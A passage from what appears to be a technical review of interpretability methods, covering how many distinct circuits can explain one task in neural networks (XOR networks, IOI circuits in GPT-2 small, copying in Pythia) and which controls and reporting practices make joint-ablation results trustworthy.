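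Adding tests can't increase the number of candidates that pass them all, because every candidate still has to pass the old tests. But the researcher has to know which tests to add. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes it as an open problem to find the interventions that distinguish them.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

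In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search completely. Their main example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They listed every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections with a path from an input to the output, and ran each one with everything else removed. Eighty-five of the circuits gave the right answer every time.

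Méloux and colleagues next listed the ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. The same neuron can often be read as more than one gate. If its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on, a cut-off of 0.3 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off of 0.7 makes it an AND gate. They worked through the layers this way and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total, excluding readings that only swap the labels 0 and 1.

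They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each placement by swapping activations between inputs, and 159 placements passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

In networks with two hidden layers of equal width, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. These are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Every network where the search found a reading had more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, lowered the count, as one would expect if the network then had less spare capacity for each gate.

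A full count is infeasible in larger networks, so Méloux and colleagues searched only part of one. They trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last few layers, which have three neurons each. Those layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain even one.

Such totals overstate the number of real alternatives because Méloux and colleagues counted every perfect circuit, minimal or not. Adding an idle connection to a working circuit therefore increases the count. The group of five components in an earlier section had 12 sufficient sets but only two minimal ones. Even so, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. The totals are also large because XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise they added, and a circuit can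 get so few cases right in many ways.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2 small

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in a language model in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. (This is not the Chen group that sorted edges into AND, OR and ADDER gates.) They started from DiscoGP, which trains a mask over the model's edges, and tested each circuit with all edges outside it set to zero. They call a circuit that passes this test a sheaf.

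To find a second circuit, they added a penalty for reusing the edges of the first. Training minimises

(task error) + λₛ(size) + λ_c(incompleteness) + λₒ(overlap),

where each λ sets the weight of its term. Incompleteness is high if the model can still do the task without the circuit. The overlap term is

(1/|E|) × Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in earlier circuits.

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, and σ(lₑ) is a value between 0 and 1 that rises as training favours keeping edge e. An edge can therefore still be reused, but reusing it carries a larger penalty than using a new one.

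On the IOI task, this produced two circuits that both gave the correct name a higher score than the incorrect one on every test prompt. The first has 1,158 edges and the second 1,289, out of about 32,500 in the model. They share 96, which is 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%, so the overlap is small but about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds shared 18.5% of their edges. On eight other benchmarks, most of them about English grammar, the penalised pairs shared between 5.1% and 11.0%.

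The two IOI circuits differ much less in their components. Of the components that appear in either circuit, 64.2% appear in both. This is partly because each circuit uses about 70% of all components, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%. Still, a researcher who compared heads and MLPs instead of edges would see two broadly similar circuits.

Chen and colleagues contrast their circuits with backup heads, which contribute little until an ablation removes the heads they replace. In their view, both circuits are active in the intact model and each supports the task independently. The completeness results limit this claim, because removing the first circuit from the model lowers accuracy to 46.2%, slightly below chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain. If either circuit were enough on its own inside the full model, as in an OR gate, the model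 should still succeed.

One possible reason is that both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share. Training rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task, so these circuits are cut sets, and under monotonicity a cut set shares at least one member with every sufficient set. A search that requires completeness therefore cannot find two fully separate circuits unless some components oppose the answer. Another possible reason is that the rest of the network favours the wrong name once the first circuit is removed.

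### Twenty circuits and their common edges

Chen and colleagues then continued until they had 20 circuits for the IOI task, with an average of 929 edges and an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together the circuits use 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appear in all of them. Twenty runs without the penalty used 6,560 different edges and shared 20 of them. A smaller set of results from another model, Pythia-160M, shows the same pattern, although its IOI circuits were only about 80% accurate.

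Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core and that their shared structure is negligible. They base this on the fact that only 11 of the 7,382 edges found across the 20 circuits, or 0.15%, appear in all of them. But that percentage falls with almost every circuit added, even if a core stays fixed, because each new circuit adds edges to the total. Three random circuits of this size would share less than one edge on average, and 20 would share none. The number of shared edges also stopped falling, reaching 11 with the sixteenth circuit and staying there for the last four.

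The same experiments provide the strongest evidence for a core. When Chen and colleagues set every edge except these 11 to zero, the model still preferred the correct name on more than 90% of prompts. The other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit raise accuracy to nearly 100%. The circuits therefore differ mostly in edges that account for a small part of the accuracy.

### The three-edge circuit

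By testing subsets of the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found a circuit of only three that reaches 86.7% accuracy alone. The edges form a single path:

1. from the token vectors to the first MLP
2. from the first MLP to the value input of head 10.7
3. from head 10.7 to the output

A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. Here the head has only its value input.

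The paper does not explain how three edges can do the task, but the known role of head 10.7 suggests an explanation. It is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. With its query and key inputs at zero, the head probably attends equally to all tokens. The repeated name occurs twice in the prompt and the correct name once, so lowering each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs would leave the correct name ahead. If this is right, the circuit gets the answer through a head that opposes the answer in the intact model. The circuit would then be sufficient for the task but provide little evidence of how the model normally does it.

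Also, Chen and colleagues removed only these edges from the full model. The table compares their results with what an OR arrangement and a simple chain would give.

| Edges removed | OR | Chain | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | 100% |
| Any one | Works | Fails | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | Works | Fails | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | Fails | Fails | 31.2% |

The measured pattern differs from both and looks like a majority rule, in which the task needs any two of the three edges. But the edges lie on one path, and cutting one already interrupts it, so it is hard to see why cutting a second should matter so much. The accuracy is also well below the 50% that guessing would give, so the model must systematically prefer the wrong name. Chen and colleagues do not explain this in the text or the appendices. A fault in the experiment is possible, and repeating it would take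 little work because there are only eight combinations to test.

If the figures are correct, they show how misleading single ablations can be. Someone who ablated the three edges one at a time would see losses of only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points and dismiss them all. Yet each pair is a minimal cut set, with an interaction of about 68 points. Under monotonicity, every sufficient circuit would then need at least one edge from each pair, and therefore at least two of the three, though no particular edge is required.

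This agrees with two further results on the full IOI task. Removing the three edges from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded them from the start, their search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

They found sparse circuits that worked without any of the three core edges, but only after splitting the prompts into two templates by the order of the names and treating each template separately. In one template the second clause begins with the second name mentioned, and in the other it begins with the first. They conclude that the core looks indispensable only because the IOI task combines two tasks.

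However, each half is easier than the full task, because the answer is always the first name mentioned in the first template and always the second name in the second template. A circuit can succeed on one template by copying the name from a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice. Success on the two halves is therefore weak evidence that the model can do the full task without the core.

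### How the criterion affects the number of circuits

Chen and colleagues also obtained different circuits without the penalty on overlap, by running ACDC on the IOI task several times with the same threshold and changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. With replacement values from corrupted prompts, the average circuit had 353 edges, and about half of them (174) appeared in every circuit. With zero ablation, the average circuit had 2,195 edges, and only about a seventh of them (302) appeared in every circuit. Edge attribution patching has no random element, but its circuits changed when Chen and colleagues used different names in the prompts, which should not affect the task.

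The Edge Pruning comparison is the most informative because it changes the criterion but keeps the search method. In one version, training rewarded circuits only for the task's answer. In the other, it used KL divergence to compare the circuit's probabilities for the whole vocabulary with the intact model's. The last column gives the overlap between the two least similar circuits.

| Task | Circuit has to match | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Lowest overlap |
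|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task answer | 320 | 35 | 644 | 0.064 |
| IOI | Whole output | 499 | 226 | 787 | 0.340 |
| Docstring | Task answer | 1,749 | 329 | 3,241 | 0.109 |
| Docstring | Whole output | 3,428 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 0.344 |

In the docstring task, the model must continue the documentation of a Python function with the right variable name. On both tasks, the stricter criterion makes the circuits much more alike. Two IOI circuits of equal size share about an eighth of their edges at an overlap of 0.064 and about half at 0.340. The stricter circuits are larger, but size alone cannot explain the increase in overlap, because random IOI circuits would overlap by less than 0.01 in either case.

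Chen and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the stricter criterion. They think that matching the whole output forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task, and that the resulting consistency is only apparent. Some of the extra edges probably are unrelated. But a criterion based only on the answer has the opposite weakness, because any circuit that puts the right name ahead passes, even if it does so in a way the model never uses. The three-edge circuit may be an example. Part of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from using too weak a criterion.

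Some differences remain under the stricter criterion, which requires a circuit to reproduce the model's full output. The two least similar IOI circuits still differ in about half their edges. Redundant edges would produce this result, since each search needs to keep only one edge from each redundant group.

### The argument that computation is distributed

Chen and colleagues propose that such variety is normal. Their "Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis" holds that a single task has several structurally distinct mechanisms with few edges in common, each of which reproduces the behaviour. Any circuit that a search finds is then one valid version among many. They support it with a counting argument, which goes as follows:

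1. Assume that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the output, so that the effect of a circuit is the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. Divide the range of possible outputs into small cells of width δ.
3. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and give nearly the same output.
4. If there are enough circuits per cell, some cell contains two that have few edges in common.
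5. If the model's lead for its chosen answer is more than twice the remaining error, the error cannot change the answer.

The number of cells is at most (2sB/δ + 1)^D, where s is the number of edges in each circuit, B is the largest contribution of any edge, and D is the number of output values the circuits have to match. This bound grows exponentially with D, which limits how many output values the argument can cover. The proof counts one edge for each head and each MLP, which gives 156 in GPT-2 small. The number of circuits of a given size is largest at s = 78, where it is about 6 × 10^45. If B is 1 logit and δ is 0.5, there are 313 levels for each output value, so the circuits outnumber the cells only up to D = 18. The argument then guarantees that two circuits match on the margins of 18 prompts. Counting all 32,500 edges would extend this to more than 500 prompts for circuits of 1,000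 edges. But the model's output has about 50,000 values for every prompt, so neither count is enough to guarantee that two circuits match on the whole output for even one prompt.

This does not refute the hypothesis, because real outputs may be concentrated in a small share of the cells, but it may explain why a loose criterion admits so many circuits. The counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other. The proof assumes that they also agree with the intact model. It also assumes the linear model in step 1, which leaves out normalisation and the interactions that make joint ablation necessary.

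### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* accepts that searches return many circuits but reaches a different conclusion about what they represent. (It shares an author, Jingcheng Niu, with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.) The researchers gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task in which the model has to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often tokens occur in the training data, and added a mixed control group. They then ran ACDC three times for each group in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

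The circuits seemed specialised, judging by their edges. Those for rare tokens were systematically larger than those for common ones, and each frequency band had some edges of its own. A researcher who looked only at the edges could have concluded that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

The researchers tested every circuit on every band. Edges that ACDC had found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also showed that the models could use them interchangeably. Repeated runs on a single band produced different circuits too, so the differences between bands partly reflect how the algorithm chooses among about equally good edges. The paper calls the mismatch "phantom specialization".

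To check that their test could have found differences if they existed, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required copying from the prompt, and another required recalling an answer memorised in training. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components, and the same procedure detected differences in both structure and function. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those for copying. The copying test could still have missed advantages of up to about one to three percentage points, depending on the model. It also compared edges between whole components, so it does not rule out specialisation at particular token positions or inside a component.

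The two papers agree on the observation but disagree about how to count mechanisms. Chen and colleagues treat circuits with few common edges as competing mechanisms, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats them as different partial records of one computation. All 20 IOI circuits share 11 edges, and those edges alone achieve high accuracy, which fits the second view better. This evidence does not settle the matter, because the copying circuits came from a different task and different models. Chen and colleagues compared the IOI circuits by edges, distribution across layers and scores. It would also help to know whether the circuits fail on the same prompts and whether ablating the same head in each changes their behavior in the same way.

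Even sets with no members in common would not settle it, because additive contributions alone can produce them, as with Yavuz's groups of neurons.

### What to report when several sets work

When the evidence allows several explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one. For a search over components or edges, this means reporting all the sets found, the members they share, and the criterion they had to meet.

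Along with the number of minimal sets found, readers need to know how many searches the researcher ran, what changed between them (the order of visits, the random seed, the prompts or a penalty on overlap), and how large and accurate each resulting set was. Unless the search was exhaustive, these sets are only a sample, so they can show that a task has at least two sufficient sets but not that there are no more.

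The most useful figure for identifying shared members is the share of runs in which each component or edge appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests keeping the edges that most runs select, which is a practical way to find stable structure but can miss redundant edges. If three edges are perfect copies and each search keeps one at random, each copy appears in about a third of the runs. A majority rule then drops all three, and the remaining circuit may not work. Researchers should therefore also look for groups of edges where nearly every run includes one edge but few include more than one, and test each group with a joint ablation.

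An edge that appears in every run may be necessary for the task, or the search method may tend to select it even when it isn't. Excluding the edge and searching again helps distinguish these cases, as Chen and colleagues did with the three-edge core. Running only the shared edges shows how much of the task they can do.

The criterion includes the measure of success, the threshold, the prompts, the replacement values and exactly what the test left intact. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, so the tested circuit includes connections that the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

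Using zero ablation and a penalty on reused edges, 20 searches for indirect object identification (IOI) circuits found circuits of 684 to 1,134 edges. Each ranked the correct name above the wrong one on at least 98.8% of prompts. All 20 contained the same 11 edges, which scored over 90% on their own. Searches that excluded three of those edges found no circuit that scored above 80% on the full mix of prompts.

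## Controls for a joint ablation

Ablating a group of components can hurt a model's performance for reasons unrelated to the group's supposed role. Ablating any group of that size might hurt performance as much, or the group might matter for every task, not just the one under study. Each control repeats the experiment with one change to rule out one such explanation.

### Checking what the code ablates

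Ablation code sometimes disables the wrong part of the network. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes an existing program for GPT-2 small that zeroed a head-sized slice of an attention layer's output after a matrix multiplication had mixed the 12 heads' results. This removed part of every head's contribution instead of one head's whole contribution.

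Huang compared the faulty version with a correct one, which zeroes the slice before the multiplication, on the task of completing a repeated four-word sequence. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. Both versions change the model's output, so a change in output does not show that the code is right. Huang tests that the ablation changes only the chosen head's slice and that switching the ablation off restores the original output exactly.

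### Random groups of the same size

Ablating random groups of the same size as the chosen group shows how much damage to expect from ablating that many components. Each random group should also have the same number of components of each type in each layer as the chosen group, because some layers and types matter more than others for almost any task.

With the corrected code, Huang used half of 200 prompts to choose the five heads with the largest effects, then measured those heads on the other half. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for random groups of five heads and 0.051 for random groups from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random groups of either kind reached 0.412. Huang could calculate these averages from existing single-head measurements, but in a joint ablation each random group needs its own run.

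If k of B random groups do at least as much damage as the chosen one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With five random groups, p cannot be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 groups and 0.001 with 1,000. Xu's closure test for clusters of heads used five, so even when ablating a cluster did more damage than ablating any of the random groups, this comparison gave only weak support for the cluster.

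A single random group can be misleading. In Pythia 1B, the random group that *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first reported gave a score of 36%, while eight others averaged 8%. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), ablating five S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B lowered accuracy on the IOI task by 32 points, while ablating one random group raised it by 5, a contrast that Xu calls "infinite". Across ten random groups, ablation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. The drop from ablating the S-inhibition heads was therefore 4.8 times the random average and 2.7 standard deviations above it. The distance in standard deviations is easier to interpret, because ratios become unstable when ablating random groups has almost no effect.

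Matching controls by layer matters most at the start of the network. Xu also chose five heads in OLMo for the task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, but all five were in the first layer, where ablating five random heads lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Most of the drop probably came from disrupting that layer.

Researchers can also match control heads on other properties. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one head in Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with similarly large output weights. Matching on more properties does not always make the test harder to pass. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports a group of 100 heads that beat all 20 random groups matched by layer and by attention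 to the image, but not all 20 matched by layer alone.

Ablating random groups often does little damage, so these controls cannot show whether any large disturbance would have produced the same result. To test that, researchers need to ablate different groups that do about as much damage as the chosen one. Gong and colleagues used such groups to check their ranking of backup heads.

### Random heads in a model of single cells

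*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Its attention weights link pairs of genes, and some researchers treat strong links as evidence that one gene regulates another. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well their links matched a database of known regulation, then zeroed groups of heads. The score was the ROC-AUC for predicting which genes respond when another gene is suppressed.

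| Heads ablated | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 "regulatory" heads | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| 50 random heads | 0.704 |

Only one of these ablations, that of 20 random heads, caused a statistically significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones, but the effect varied between random groups. Ablating 50 random heads did almost nothing. Ablating three further random groups lowered the score by 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.0028, and only the last drop was significant.

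The way the score was measured may explain the result. Zeroing all 18 heads in layer 14 or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 left the score exactly the same. Kendiukhov reports a score of 0.704 for the attention weights in layer 13. If the ablation tests used those weights too, nothing later in the network could affect the score. Attention matches known regulation best in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may come too late to affect it. Random heads from the whole model would include earlier ones. Comparing the top-ranked heads with random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer would test whether this accounts for the contrast.

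Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed the model's internal activations and final outputs. In one check, disrupting the regulatory heads changed the outputs 23 times as much as disrupting random heads. These checks don't show that the interventions could affect the score. A positive control, an ablation that should change the score if the method works, would test this. Zeroing the MLP in layer 8 lowered the score by 0.005, so at least some earlier components do affect it. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, in which the method recovers regulation already known to be causal.

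### Values from other inputs of the same kind

Ablating a group can do far more damage than ablating random groups, even if the group carries no information about the input. Yavuz found such a group in Study 1, which used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two answers labelled A and B. Yavuz chose 12 neurons, mainly by the effect of zeroing them, and measured the margin between the correct letter and the other one.

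| Neurons | Replacement | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 chosen | Zero | 27% |
| 12 random, from the same layers | Zero | 0% |
| 12 chosen | Values from questions with the same correct letter | 0% |
| 12 chosen | Values from questions with the other correct letter | −1% |
| 12 chosen | Average over other capital questions | 0% |

The group also passed the other checks. The joint effects were almost exactly the sums of the single effects, and no pair had an interaction above the threshold. The pattern held for new wordings, and zeroing the same neurons on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24%. A researcher who saw only these results might conclude that the neurons store facts about capitals.

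But replacing the neurons' values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, so there is no evidence that they carry anything specific to a question, whether the city or the correct letter. Their activations hardly varied, with a median deviation of 0.12 from a neuron's average on the other questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing removed this nearly constant signal, on which the answer evidently depends, while swapping values between questions left it in place. Zeroing also had an effect on new questions because the same constant was present there.

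All the replacement values came from capital questions in the same format, so the neurons could still signal that the prompt was such a question. Substituting values from unrelated text would test this. If that reduced the margin, the neurons would probably carry something common to these prompts, though the reduction could also come from putting the network in an unusual state. In Study 2, by contrast, values from a different question caused much of the damage, so those neurons depended on the input.

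### Damage to other tasks

A group may carry information about the input but serve many tasks. To detect this, researchers ablate the same group while the model performs a different task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies this control to six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

For each example, the researchers took the 10% of components with the highest scores from a gradient-based method. A task's circuit contained every component that appeared for at least half of its examples. They zeroed each circuit, tested the model on 200 held-out examples of every task, and calculated

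specificity gap = (accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost from ablating the other five tasks' circuits).

If ablating the task's own circuit lowers performance on the task by 60 points and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 59 on average, the gap is 1. The researchers repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons instead of whole heads and MLPs, and used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

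| Circuit made of | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

For most tasks, ablating the circuit of heads and MLPs did more damage than ablating a random group with the same number of each. These circuits therefore passed the random control, but they were not specific to their tasks. Mean ablation gave similar gaps, of 1.6 and 6.9 points. One reason the circuits were not specific is that they shared components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs.

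Shared components do not fully explain the result. The researchers also ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this damaged other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit was ablated. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

Accuracy may also fail to show some specificity. If two ablations both reduce accuracy on a task to chance, the gap between them is zero even if one lowers the margin much further. The neuron circuits are more specific to a task, but they covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example, so they describe little of what the scoring method found on any one prompt.

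Huang used arithmetic as the second task for the five heads chosen on the copying task. Their average effect was 0.139 larger on copying than on arithmetic, but 7.8% of random groups showed at least as large a difference. With 500 prompts instead of 200, the difference fell to 0.056 and the share of random groups rose to 27.4%. These heads clearly matter more for copying than random heads do, but there is no good evidence that they are specific to copying. Arithmetic was also a weak control because GPT-2 small answered none of the questions correctly even without ablation, so a task the model can do would be better.

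A broader test is to measure the model's loss on ordinary text. If the ablation greatly increases loss on unrelated articles, much of its effect on the task may be general damage to the model.

### The same groups in other models

Xu tested whether a result from one model holds in others, using four tasks and three models with about a billion active parameters. For each task, Xu selected groups of heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy. The table shows the group whose ablation reduced accuracy the most in each case. "Task heads" are those that attend to the words the task seems to require.

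| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 points | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Choosing a later year | Task heads, −69 | Task heads, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Continuing a sequence | Task heads, −38 | Task heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Recalling who lives in which city | Task heads, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

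On the IOI task, a different group matters most in each model, so researchers cannot assume that the roles Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small matter as much in other models. Xu's claim that no two of the 12 combinations share the same main group at a similar effect size is slightly overstated, because OLMo and OLMoE give similar results in the last row.

The −16 in the last row is for a corrected group of heads. Ablating the task heads that Xu first selected in Pythia raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Most of those heads attended mainly to the first token, and excluding heads of that kind produced a group that the task does depend on. In OLMo, the same filter removed the heads that mattered for the task.

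Pythia's IOI results also show why components need to be tested together. Ablating the name movers raised accuracy by 7 points, and ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33. If these effects were additive, ablating both groups would lower accuracy by 26 points, but it fell by 53, an interaction of +27. Xu had classed the name movers as heads that show the right attention pattern without causing the behaviour. The joint result makes that classification doubtful.

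Xu reports that GPT-2 small favours the correct name on only 57% of the IOI prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on very similar sentences. Xu's figure needs checking, because an error in the test of GPT-2 small may explain the difference.

### Measuring the noise floor

Rounding can change the result even when the prompt and the ablation stay the same. Many models run in bfloat16, a compact number format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a logit in that range by up to 0.0625. A pair interaction combines four margins, each the difference between two logits. Final rounding of these eight logits can by itself cause an error of up to 0.5, so an apparent interaction of 0.3 could be an artefact.

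Yavuz measured the noise in Study 2 by repeating 30 ablations per question with a different batch size and without reusing stored calculations, then taking the largest discrepancy. Yavuz also included an unmodified prompt in every batch and measured each effect against it, so that differences between batches would not be mistaken for effects. For Study 1, Yavuz switched to the more precise float32 format because bfloat16 was too coarse to measure single neurons.

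### Choosing on one set of prompts and confirming on another

Researchers who test many groups will find some apparent effects by chance. Suppose that none of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small interact, that the errors are normal, and that a researcher keeps every pair whose measured interaction is more than three standard errors from zero. Each pair has a 0.27% chance of passing, so the expected number of false results is

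10,296 × 0.0027 ≈ 28.

For the model's 487,344 triples, it would be about 1,300.

The pairs are not independent, because each head's single ablation enters the calculation for 143 pairs. The expected number of false pairs is still 28, but they tend to cluster. A head may seem to interact with many others because of one noisy measurement. The expected number rises if the researcher estimates the standard errors from few prompts. With ten normally distributed values per pair, the chance of a false pass is about 1.5%, which gives roughly 150 false pairs.

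A stricter threshold of 4.6 standard errors keeps the chance of even one false pair below about 5%, but it also discards many real interactions. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Kendiukhov used, limits the expected share of false pairs among those the researcher keeps.

Another remedy is to choose pairs on one half of the prompts and test them on the other. Suppose 100 pairs pass in the first half, including the expected 28 false ones. The researcher then tests only those 100 on the second half and keeps a pair if its interaction has the same sign and again exceeds three standard errors. A false pair has about a 0.00135 chance of passing, so the expected number of false pairs left is 28 × 0.00135, or about 0.04. The estimates are less precise, however, because halving the prompts makes each standard error about 1.4 times as large.

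The second half also gives a less biased estimate of each interaction's size. If the true interaction is 0.2 and the standard error is 0.1, the pair passes the first test only when the measured value exceeds 0.3, so every such pair that passes looks at least 50% stronger than it is. The second measurement does not have this bias if the researcher reports it for every pair that passed the first test, not just those that pass again.

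This works only if the researcher has not used the second half to choose the threshold, the replacement values or the measure of success. New prompts with the same template test only for chance variation in the prompts, so the researcher needs prompts with different wording to test whether the result depends on the template.

### What to report

A report of a joint ablation should contain:

- **The intervention:** the exact components and token positions, the replacement values and their source, and a check that the code changes only what it should.
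- **The effects:** the clean margin, every single effect and the joint effect on the same scale, with confidence intervals and the expected joint effect.
- **The random groups:** how many there were, which properties they matched, and the full spread of their effects.
- **The content control:** the effect of replacing the group's values with those from other inputs of the same kind.
- **The specificity control:** the effect on other tasks that the model can do and on unrelated text.
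- **The selection:** how many groups the researcher tested, how they chose the reported one, and its effect on held-out prompts.
- **The noise floor:** the number format and the largest difference between repeated measurements.
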